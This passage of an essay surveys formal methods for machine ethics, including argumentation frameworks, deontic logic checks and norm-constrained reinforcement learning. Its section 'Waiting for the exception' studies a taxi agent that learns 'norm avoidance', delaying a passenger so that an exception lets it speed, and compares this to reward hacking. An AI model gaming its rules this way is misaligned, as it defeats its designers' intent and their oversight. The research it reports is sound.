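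Testing value-based frameworks for consistency takes some care, because an audience can accept both an argument and its attacker. People who ranked life first accepted both that Hal was justified in taking the insulin and that infringing property rights is wrong. If the designer had worded the second conclusion as "Hal was not justified", these people would have accepted a contradiction. Conflicting duties raise a similar problem. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* points out that in logics that allow moral conflicts, a duty to do something is consistent with a duty not to do it. Having and not having the same duty is always inconsistent. Whether a moral dilemma fails the test therefore depends partly on how the designer words it.

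A system that fails these tests may give a nurse instructions she cannot follow. Passing them is only a minimal requirement, though, since even a gate whose only rule is to keep everyone out would pass.

### Does the ranking do its job?

Brewka and Eiter proposed two principles for reasoning with priorities, which *Warranted Derivations of Preferred Answer* (2011) reproduces. In plain words, they are:

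1. If two sets of conclusions come from the same rules except for one rule each, the set that uses the lower-ranked of those two rules is not preferred.
2. If a set of conclusions is preferred, it stays preferred when someone adds a rule whose conditions it does not meet.

The first principle rules out Greedy's answer to Corporal O'Reilly's puzzle. Both candidate answers use the Captain's order, but Greedy's adds the Major's order and the other adds the Colonel's. Optimization drops the Captain's order, so its answer is not one of these candidates. All three procedures satisfy the second principle, because a norm whose condition never holds cannot contribute an obligation.

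Both principles are open to dispute. *Preferred Answer Sets for Ordered Logic Programs* modifies the first because that principle ignores rules that a set of conclusions violates. *Warranted Derivations of Preferred Answer* rejects the second, but agrees with Brewka and Eiter that such principles are useful for classifying methods, even for people who do not accept them.

*A Family of Descriptive Approaches To Preferred Answer Sets* (2014) includes a further requirement. If a set of rules has an answer before anyone ranks the rules, it should still have one afterwards. This matters for a machine that has to act. Šimko (2012), in *Preferred Answer Sets*, discusses a program that fails the requirement under Brewka and Eiter's own method. A version for the gate has two rules:

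- Open the gate unless a race is on (higher rank).
- Assume a race is on unless someone has cancelled it (lower rank).

Nobody has cancelled the race, so it is on and the first rule does not apply. The rules don't conflict, and this is the only answer they allow. But the method tries to apply the higher-ranked rule before establishing whether there is a race, so it produces no preferred answer.

Puzzles like O'Reilly's serve as test cases for the same purpose, but they are more useful for finding out what a procedure does than for ranking it against others. A procedure that succeeds on one puzzle may fail on another, as the party, the clinic and the library showed. Liao and colleagues note that researchers also criticise logics that leave out the disputed patterns of inference, because these logics then explain too little.

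### How long does the calculation take?

Computing time is rarely a problem for a single ranking of values. According to Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, a program can find which arguments one audience accepts in a number of steps roughly proportional to the total number of arguments and attacks.

It is much harder to tell whether an argument is acceptable to every audience, or to at least one. With k values there are k! complete rankings. At a million rankings per second, checking them all would take under four seconds for ten values, but some 77,000 years for twenty, which have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, consider it impractical even for ten values, which may be too pessimistic for a small framework.

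Dunne and Bench-Capon give good reason to doubt that any method, even one that avoids trying every ranking, is always fast. They prove that deciding subjective acceptance, acceptance by at least one audience, is **NP-complete**. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check quickly. Here, the evidence is a ranking under which the audience accepts the argument. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

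Deciding whether an argument is objectively accepted, meaning accepted by every audience, is **co-NP-complete**. Problems in co-NP have quickly checkable evidence for a "no" answer, which here is a single ranking under which the argument is not accepted.

Dunne and Bench-Capon's proof turns a logic puzzle into a value-based framework. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", is satisfied. For each variable, they build a ring of four arguments that alternate between two values. Ranking one value higher makes two of the arguments acceptable, which represents "true", and the opposite ranking makes the other two acceptable, which represents "false". Each clause becomes an attack on a target argument, and a ring argument defeats that attack if its variable satisfies the clause.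 Some audience accepts the target exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a method that always found such an audience quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly.

An auditor may want to know whether admitting the ambulance depends on ranking life above quiet. Dunne and Bench-Capon call such a pair of values critical if some audience that ranks life higher accepts the argument, but no audience that ranks quiet higher does. They prove that identifying critical pairs, which combines a question in NP with one in co-NP, is harder under standard assumptions than deciding either kind of acceptance.

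Kim and colleagues show that the acceptance problems remain hard even when at most two arguments share each value, disproving a conjecture by Dunne. This holds even for frameworks with only one attack between arguments of the same value. The problems do become manageable if the arguments also divide into two groups with no attacks inside either group. Using only two values is more reliable, since there are then only two rankings to try.

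Defeasible logic is faster than many other logics for defeasible reasoning. Maher proves in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that a program can derive every conclusion of a theory without variables in time proportional to the theory's size. Those other logics have no such guarantee, partly because of how they treat conflicts between unranked rules. When two such rules conflict, defeasible logic applies neither and continues. Default logic lets a reasoner apply either one, so twenty separate conflicts can produce over a million combinations.

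This simple method handles circular rules poorly. Maher notes that from the single rule "if p, then p", the logic cannot prove p but also cannot establish that p is unprovable. Suppose a designer gives the gate two rules: a siren indicates an emergency, and an emergency indicates a siren. A car then arrives with no siren. No evidence triggers either rule, but the logic cannot rule out an emergency because each rule depends on the other. It therefore can't dismiss the emergency permission or derive the driver's duty to stay out.

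Rules with variables can also remove the speed advantage. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) presents a later defeasible logic in which inference takes linear time without variables but exponential time in general. A rule about any vehicle, path and pedestrian represents a million separate rules if there are a hundred of each.

Fast reasoning matters when a patient is waiting, but speed is not evidence that the verdict is right, because a system that refused every request would also be fast.

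### Passing for a moral person

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a moral version of the Turing test. A judge talks about morality with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which more often than by chance. But the judge might recognize the machine because it is morally better than people, so the three considered a second version, in which judges compare what the person and the machine did and pick the less moral one. People often behave badly, though, so matching them may be too low a standard.

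Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that imitation is the wrong basis for a test. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges, by reasoning badly, or while behaving less well than it is capable of. They proposed that designers instead verify that a machine's reasoning is transparent and reliably leads to acceptable behaviour. Their objection is especially strong for argumentation and ranked norms, whose main attraction is that people can inspect the reasons. A gate that prints a list of accepted arguments within a millisecond would fail the imitation test, and adding a delay would raise its score without making its decisions more ethical.

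Eyal Aharoni and colleagues published a modified version of the test in 2024. American adults rated moral evaluations by the language model GPT-4 above those written by people on almost every quality, including trustworthiness. They also identified which evaluations came from the model at a rate above chance. GPT-4 therefore failed the first version of the test and did well on something like the second, but neither result shows how it reached its evaluations.

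Michael and Susan Anderson's "ethical Turing test" compares a machine's choices with those of experts, without requiring the machine to imitate a human. They used it to test principles in four domains, all produced by GenEth, the program that also learned the eldercare robot's principle. Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the output of the principles.

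This is useful evidence because the ethicists could have disagreed with the program, but the figure slightly overstates the program's performance. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed on every question. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions also came from cases that GenEth had learned from. The rate counts an unnecessary reminder and a failure to call for help as one wrong answer each, although the second is a worse mistake. It should also be compared with how often ethicists agree with one another. If they agree 85% of the time, the program does about as well as another ethicist would.

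Many of the systems in the earlier sections, including Dennis and Perea del Olmo's program and Liao and colleagues' Jiminy, rely on examples their designers chose. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* leaves developing libraries of increasingly complex benchmarks to future work.

### Do the explanations help?

An argument graph is well suited to explaining why a machine did one thing and not another. If the gate turns a driver away, it can show her the argument for letting her in, the argument that defeated it, and the lack of an acceptable reply. It can also show her that an open emergency call would have changed the result. These are the reasons the program used, whereas a system that composes its explanation afterwards may give reasons that had no influence on the decision.

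The explanation goes back only as far as the designer's inputs. The gate can show the driver that quiet outranks her convenience, but it can't show why unless somebody has added arguments about that ranking to the graph.

People may also interpret the graph differently from how the program evaluates it. In experiments published in 2010, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues tested the case where B defeats A and C defeats B. In Dung's framework, C restores A completely. Participants became more confident in A when they learned of C, but not as confident as they had been before they heard B. Likewise, someone who hears that an ambulance is answering an emergency call, and then that the call was cancelled, may be less sure that the ambulance must stay out than if nobody had mentioned an emergency. Bodanza and Freidin's participants paid more attention to the values than to the attacks.

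Neither experiment tested explanations from a working machine. A good test would measure whether people who read the gate's explanations can predict its next decision, or find a mistake the experimenters planted in its ranking. Asking whether they trust the gate would not be enough, because a clear explanation might make them trust a bad ranking.

### Verifying ethical choices

In 2016, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to ethical choices in scenarios involving unmanned aircraft. Their agents have a ranking of ethical principles and should choose the least unethical plan when every available plan violates some principle. A model checker can verify that they do so in every state of a model.

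A designer could similarly check that the park gate always opens when a genuine ambulance is waiting and the path is clear. Ordinary testing might miss a failure that occurs only when two ambulances arrive during a race while the loudspeaker is broken. A model checker would find it, provided the model includes all these conditions. But the gate would also pass with any ranking it follows correctly, even a bad one.

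The LogiKEy method tests the norms themselves. Designers write a deontic logic and a set of norms in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program for building and checking formal proofs). They can replace the logic without building new reasoning tools. Automated theorem provers search for proofs that a conclusion follows from the norms. Model finders search for a possible situation in which all the norms hold at once. If they find one, the norms are consistent.

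*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* works through a case about the GDPR:

1. A company must process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase that data.
3. If it processes data lawfully, it must keep the data.
4. It has unlawfully processed the data of Peter, a European.

The first two norms come from the GDPR. The third represents a separate duty, such as one agreed with a customer. This is a contrary-to-duty problem like the one about Jones and his neighbours. Standard deontic logic fails in the same way, by deriving duties both to keep Peter's data and to erase it.

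The model finder found no situation in which all four statements held. A theorem prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds, and it also derived a duty to kill someone called Mary.

The designers then tried system E, a logic that Lennart Åqvist developed. It writes conditional duties as ○(x/a), which means that x holds in the best situations where a holds. The norms no longer conflict. In the best situations overall, the company processes Peter's data lawfully and keeps it. In the best situations where it has processed the data unlawfully, the company erases the data. The model finder confirmed that the norms were consistent and found a situation in which they all hold but there is no duty to kill Mary. The theorem provers ran out of time before deriving a contradiction. They might have succeeded with more time, but the model shows that no contradiction follows from the norms.

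The three queries for system E do not include whether the company must now erase Peter's data. System E doesn't derive an unconditional duty from a conditional duty and a fact alone. The designer has to ask what is obligatory given that the law protects the data and the company processed it unlawfully, and the second norm then requires erasure. It is worth checking both that a theory has the consequences people want and that it lacks absurd ones.

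Isabelle's model finders search only for finite models, so they returned no useful result for a temporal logic of action that requires infinite models.

David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller applied the same approach to a whole ethical argument, Alan Gewirth's defence of his Principle of Generic Consistency, which is related to the golden rule. The tools verified the main steps and helped find and fix some minor problems. Philosophers have disputed Gewirth's argument for decades, and this work does not show that his premises are true. But anyone who accepts the formal version as a fair statement of the argument and rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its premises.

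### A gate that puts the lawn above life

Suppose that the designer of the park gate ranks the state of the lawn above life. One argument supports admitting the ambulance because someone may die, and another supports keeping it out because its tyres would mark the grass. The two arguments attack each other, but the attack based on life fails because life ranks lower, so the gate stays shut and the patient dies.

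| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Consistency and closure | Passes, because the only accepted duty is to keep the gate shut |
| Use of priorities | Passes, because the higher-ranked value prevails |
| Speed | Passes, with two arguments and two attacks |
| Explanation | Passes, because "the lawn outranks life" is brief and accurate |
| Model checking against the ranking | Passes, because the gate follows its ranking in every state |
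| Agreement with ethicists | Fails, if someone asks about this case |

The theorem that each audience has exactly one non-empty extension holds even when the audience's ranking of values is terrible. In Dunne and Bench-Capon's version of the insulin case, people who rank property above life get a definite answer, just as everyone else does.

The ethicists' test detects the problem only if the questions include a suitable case. Suppose another gate ranks residents' lives first, the lawn second and visitors' lives last. If every patient in the test is a resident, the gate could agree with the ethicists on every question. Agreement on randomly chosen cases is also weak evidence, because two very different rankings may give the same answer to most of them. It would be better to look for cases in which plausible rankings disagree. Critical pairs can help find these cases, because they identify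 the comparisons on which a verdict depends.

Someone still has to judge those cases. Ethicists, residents and former patients may disagree, and even an official consensus can be terrible, as it was in the American courts of the 1850s. People's judgements are better evidence if they know the relevant facts and would give the same answer whether they expected to be the patient or the owner of the lawn. They should also see what their ranking implies in other cases and be able to revise either the ranking or their judgements. John Rawls called the result of this mutual adjustment "reflective equilibrium".

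Records of what happens at the gate can also help. They might show that the ranking leads to two deaths a year and saves forty square metres of grass, which would probably persuade most people who had chosen it without thinking about emergencies to change it. These records would not prove wrong someone who understood all this and still preferred to protect the lawn, so the other residents would have to decide whether to let him program the gate.

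## Can formal norms govern a system that learns?

Every gate described so far derives its decisions from norms or values that somebody wrote down. Many machines instead learn what to do by trial and error. What they learn is stored as numbers, so a designer who looks inside will find no rule about ambulances to inspect or rank.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. From these rewards it learns a policy, which specifies an action for each state. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. When a step earns reward R and leads to state s′, the agent revises the estimate:

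Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(R + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The learning rate α controls how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ controls how much weight future rewards get. The formula has no term for norms. A formal layer can impose them by blocking some of the policy's actions, changing the rewards the learner receives, or checking the learner's proposals before anyone uses them.

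### Blocking forbidden moves

In 2021, Emery Neufeld and colleagues built a "normative supervisor" that restricts an agent's actions. Before each move, the supervisor translates the current state into facts, adds the norms as rules of defeasible deontic logic, and uses a theorem prover to work out which actions the rules forbid. The agent then chooses the action it ranks highest among the rest. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor scores them by how much of the normative system they violate and allows only those that violate the least.

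In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) tested the method on a small version of Pac-Man, with one ghost on a 5 × 3 grid. Eating the ghost earns 200 points, but a norm requires Pac-Man to be benevolent. Two constitutive norms connect this duty to the game: eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person counts as not being benevolent.

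The supervisor stopped Pac-Man from eating ghosts, but it also made him play much worse. He won 46.6% of 1,000 test games, compared with 68.5% when unsupervised, and his average score fell from 442 to 25. He had learned to play without the norm, and the supervisor intervened only when he was about to break it. Neufeld compares this to a car that is stopped at the entrance to a private road and has to turn back, when it could have taken another route from the start.

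### Punishing them during training

Neufeld's solution is to use the same theorem prover during training. The agent receives a second reward, which is −1 if the prover can show that its action is forbidden and 0 otherwise. It learns separate estimates for game points and violations. It can then either add the two, with a weight on violations, or first select the actions with the best violation estimate and then choose the one among them that is expected to earn the most points. In the small game, both methods produced the same policy.

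| How the norm is enforced | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Supervisor | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Penalties in training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

With penalties alone, Pac-Man ate a ghost about once every seven games. With both the penalties and the supervisor, he ate one ghost in 1,000 games, when he collided with it just as he swallowed the pellet that made it edible.

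Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are best at avoiding violations, because doubling every penalty doubles every total. But if the agent adds weighted penalties to its points, the designer still has to find a large enough weight, since a penalty of 1 with a weight of 100 won't deter Pac-Man from eating a ghost worth 200 points. If the agent instead puts avoiding violations strictly before earning points, no weight is needed, but another problem can arise. In a larger maze, where the agent had to rely on approximate estimates, the strict version stayed at its starting position, where it could not break the norm.

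The weighted version did better in that maze. Pac-Man ate 1.67 ghosts per game without norms, 0.043 with the supervisor, 0.034 with penalties and 0.021 with both, and won 90% to 92% of games in all four cases. But when Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts, the version trained with penalties kept avoiding them. The learner's description of the maze recorded how many ghosts were near but not their colour, so the learner could not pick up an exception for blue ones. The supervisor applied the permission correctly because it had its own description of the facts. After Neufeld added colour to the learner's description, the learner ate blue ghosts freely, but it also ate 20 orange ones in 1,000 games.

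Penalties also handle contrary-to-duty obligations badly. Suppose a robot ought to wait, ought to go slowly if it does not wait, and can also go fast. Since it can take only one action at a time, the duty to wait forbids both going slowly and going fast. Both carry the same penalty, so the robot has no incentive to choose the slower one. Neufeld suggests grading penalties by how much of the normative system an action violates. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the supervisor with a different kind of solver, using constraints that a solution may break for a penalty, a natural way to represent such grades.

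### Stakeholders who judge a taxi

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis presented in March 2026, combines Neufeld's learner with the Jiminy. The original Jiminy advises a machine before it acts. In the new design, called π-NoCCHIO, stakeholders' stand-ins judge the result of each action during training:

1. The program turns the new state into facts, and each stand-in uses its constitutive norms to turn the facts into arguments.
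2. For each regulative norm, the program draws a graph that contains the norm itself as an argument, along with any arguments for exceptions and replies to them.
3. It computes the grounded extension. If the norm belongs to it and the agent has not complied, the signal is −1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. The agent adds up the signals and uses the total to update its estimate of future violations.

Suppose an autonomous taxi stops on a city road beside a nearly empty car park. A norm forbids vehicles from stopping on the road. The taxi company's stand-in argues that taxis are an exception, and the police's stand-in replies that there is parking nearby. Nothing attacks the reply, so it defeats the exception and restores the norm, and the taxi receives a reward of −1.

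After training, the taxi might have these estimates for a customer waiting by the road:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

It first discards the actions that involve a violation, then chooses 50 km/h and heads for the car park.

By default, every norm counts equally, so two trivial violations count as worse than one grave one. Alcaraz suggests giving the norms weights or separate signals. If two arguments about a norm attack each other, a ranking of stakeholders can settle which prevails. If the ranking leaves the norm undecided, the signal is 0, the same as for full compliance, so the taxi learns to treat the two alike. Discounting can also distort the signal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 60 steps away counts for about 55% as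 much as an immediate one, so the agent can reduce its penalty by postponing violations it cannot avoid. Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations when the task has a fixed end.

The designers can remove the stand-ins after training, which keeps the stakeholders' information private. But the taxi then drives using estimates, with no arguments available. After an accident, investigators could reconnect the stand-ins to find out which norms applied. That would show whether the taxi should have stopped, but not why its policy led it to drive on.

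Alcaraz tested the design on a 10 × 10 grid with three norms that prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without violating any norm. It lost two points by taking a step back before collecting its passenger, because its state did not show exactly when morning ended. In another version, the program switched the speed limit back on at random, to imitate a human operator, and the taxi learned to obey.

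A more tolerant version can accept a slightly worse violation estimate in return for a higher reward. When Alcaraz allowed the agent one violation on a map with a tempting short cut, it drove across the pavement. The tolerance also stops the agent from rejecting a good action because of a tiny error in its estimates, but the agent can't limit the tolerance to such errors.

### Waiting for the exception

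In one of these tests, Alcaraz removed the penalty for time spent before the taxi picked up its passenger. In this environment, a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, and a late taxi may exceed the speed limit. The taxi learned an unintended strategy of waiting for evening, collecting the passenger and speeding to the destination. It earned the maximum reward, 140.5, with no violations.

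Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend. Neufeld's learner is also prone to norm avoidance. Alcaraz answers the suggestion that designers should simply write norms more carefully by saying that conceptual flaws have gone unnoticed many times in the history of computer science.

It is hard to say exactly what the taxi did wrong. A driver who waits until 6 p.m., when parking becomes free, also avoids a rule by waiting, and nobody minds. The difference seems to be the purpose of the exception. Late taxis may speed so that passengers are not delayed, but this taxi caused a delay so that it could speed. A count of violations can't represent that difference. An AATS+V could, if the designer labelled waiting as demoting the passenger's time.

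Alcaraz proposes definitions of norm avoidance and compares ways to reduce it in small test environments. The environments differ in whether the agent or something else defeats the norm, whether the agent can reach its goal while fully complying, and whether a second goal would require the agent to trigger the exception anyway. Even the first distinction is hard to draw, because the taxi doesn't cause evening to arrive. Any remedy must also avoid interfering with the driver who has the parking space.

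### Learning the exceptions from behaviour

Someone has to supply the stand-ins' arguments, and busy customers are unlikely to draw argument graphs themselves. Alcaraz therefore reviews programs that extract norms from behaviour or text. Learning by watching people is safe but can miss prohibitions, since a norm that everyone obeys leaves no violations to observe. A program that learns by trial and error discovers prohibitions by breaking them. One program that reads bug reports from software projects misses about a quarter of the norms (recall 0.74), and about a quarter of what it reports is wrong (precision 0.73).

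His own algorithm, ARIA, starts from a known norm and looks for its exceptions in records of situations and whether someone took a particular action in each. Every recorded feature, such as "time = night", becomes a possible argument, and another argument represents taking the action. ARIA searches for attacks between these arguments that reproduce the recorded decisions. To predict a new decision, it deletes the arguments that don't fit the facts and checks whether the action is in the grounded extension. It can also include arguments that apply only when a fact is absent, because some conditions can't be expressed without them. In an example about rating cars, a car's three doors would have kept it out of the top class, but its five or more seats defeated that argument.

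Exceptions learned in this way describe what people do, which may not be what they ought to do. If most drivers speed on empty roads at night, ARIA could record night as an exception to the speed limit. Alcaraz makes a similar objection to a method by Scheutz and Little that infers obligations from observed behaviour. The method assumes that nobody in the data is misbehaving, and it cannot distinguish a norm from a convenience, such as taking the lift to the tenth floor.

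ARIA can also explain an opaque system's decision whenever ARIA's graph gives the same answer. But as with any explanation produced after a decision, the reasons it gives may not have influenced that decision.

### Is a penalty a reason?

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask what would make it correct to call a learned policy moral. Metanormative theory studies the structure that morality shares with other domains, such as law and self-interest. It distinguishes overall verdicts, such as "right" and "required", from the considerations that contribute to them. For example, if someone misses a dinner they promised to attend because they are saving a drowning child, saving the child is right overall, but the promise is still a reason to go, as Ross thought.

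Knoks and Slavkovik think actions and policies can be right or wrong by the standard of a reward function, provided that morality has a function of its own. They are more doubtful about treating a reward as a reason. There are usually several different kinds of reasons for and against an action, whereas a reward is a single number. For example, going for a run is good for your health but unpleasant, and a reward of 2 doesn't record either fact.

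They apply this analysis to three earlier systems:

- Abel and colleagues' agent is unsure whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them, so it asks first. The reward is 1 for baking in one state and 3 for killing three people in the other. By the system's own moral function, killing is then the best thing to do.
- Noothigattu and colleagues taught Pac-Man to spare ghosts by learning rewards from demonstrations. Those rewards mix moral penalties with game points, so Knoks and Slavkovik find no principled basis for calling the resulting policy moral.
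- Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give each value its own reward function and rank the functions. This allows for different kinds of moral reason, but the ranking is the same in every situation, and the agent's own achievement may rank above some ethical values.

The objection to a fixed ranking also applies to many of the value rankings in earlier sections. A promise matters less than the child's welfare when she is drowning, but it might matter more if she only wanted an ice cream. Alcaraz's design partly avoids this problem, because arguments about the situation determine whether each norm applies. It also keeps violations separate from the taxi's reward and gives priority to avoiding them. But Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish being moral from complying with norms that somebody has stipulated to be moral, and π-NoCCHIO guarantees at most such compliance.

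Alcaraz thinks that trading moral values against success at a task is acceptable in ethics and becomes a problem only with norms, which are not negotiable. Knoks and Slavkovik object that an agent that sometimes resolves such trade-offs in favour of its own goals has learned to behave immorally. Alcaraz's view suits small matters, such as how many minutes a taxi should spend being polite. It is much less plausible when a life is at stake, and a single weighted sum treats both kinds of case the same way.

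Knoks and Slavkovik favour systems that explain overall verdicts by the reasons that contribute to them. For work that uses the idea of reasons, they cite Canavotto and Horty's model of precedent, Faroldi's *Reasons-based artificial agents* (2026), and a 2024 paper by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit on estimating the weights of reasons with metaheuristics (general-purpose search methods).

Learning weights would spare the designer from inventing them, but different sets of weights can fit the same few verdicts. Suppose the gatekeeper opens the gate for one emergency despite the promise to residents, and for another despite the need for quiet. Weights of 5 for the emergency, 3 for the promise and 1 for quiet fit both decisions. So do weights of 5, 3 and 4. If the promise and quiet both count against opening and their weights add up, the gate opens under the first set, by 5 to 4, but stays shut under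 the second, by 7 to 5.

### Language models that write the logic

A language model can translate a story into formal statements, and a solver can then check them. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses this method to prepare moral dilemmas for training. The model Gemma-4 31B reads four classical works and, for each dilemma it finds, writes a premise P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. The solver Z3 accepts the dilemma if P is consistent with each duty separately but not with both together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed (84%). Pairing each accepted dilemma with five ethical outlooks, from Kantian ethics to care ethics, gave 780 training prompts.

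Z3 can establish that the formulas conflict, but not that they match the story. If the model were given the story about the ambulance and the children's race and wrote the duties as "open the gate now" and "keep it shut", Z3 would confirm a dilemma, even though the gate could stop the race first and then open. The 84% therefore measures logical coherence, not correct translation. A rejection also doesn't show whether the story contains no real conflict or the model formalised a real one badly.

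According to the paper's full title, training models on moral arguments that they themselves reward makes them "decisive but pliable". This combination is awkward in an adviser, because a firm answer that yields to pressure misleads people about how well its reasons support it.

The AMAeval benchmark in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) tests whether language models can produce explicit chains of moral reasoning, using both deduction and abduction, which works back from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. This is more informative than checking verdicts alone, but a model can produce an excellent argument that has no effect on its answer. Changing a premise can test whether the answer depends on the argument. If a model's argument is that the ambulance may enter because of an emergency, removing the emergency from the written argument should change the answer.

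When a machine acts directly on a solver's result, the displayed argument does determine the output. The weak point is then the translation of the situation into the solver's input. If a model reads "the call was cancelled" and writes "emergency", the machine will open the gate because of a valid argument with a false premise.

### Rankings written in prose

Developers can also skip the solver and give a language model ranked instructions in ordinary prose, for example that the platform's instructions outrank a company's, which outrank a user's. If one instruction asks for a reply in French and a higher one asks for English, the ranking is clear. It is less clear with these three:

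- The user asks for a table (rank 1).
- The company forbids formatting marks (rank 2).
- The platform requires formatting marks in every table (rank 3).

This has the same structure as Corporal O'Reilly's puzzle. Greedy produces a table without marks, Reduction produces a table with marks, and Optimization requires a reply without marks and drops the request for a table. Each breaks a different instruction, and the rule "follow the higher-ranked instruction if two conflict" doesn't determine which result is correct. A compliance test that uses only direct contradictions won't detect this problem, because all three procedures agree in those cases.

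A solver at least applies the same procedure every time, and a designer can look up that procedure. A language model may resolve the conflict differently from one conversation to the next. But a model that reads prose may respond to the elderly user's fall even if nobody wrote a norm about falls.
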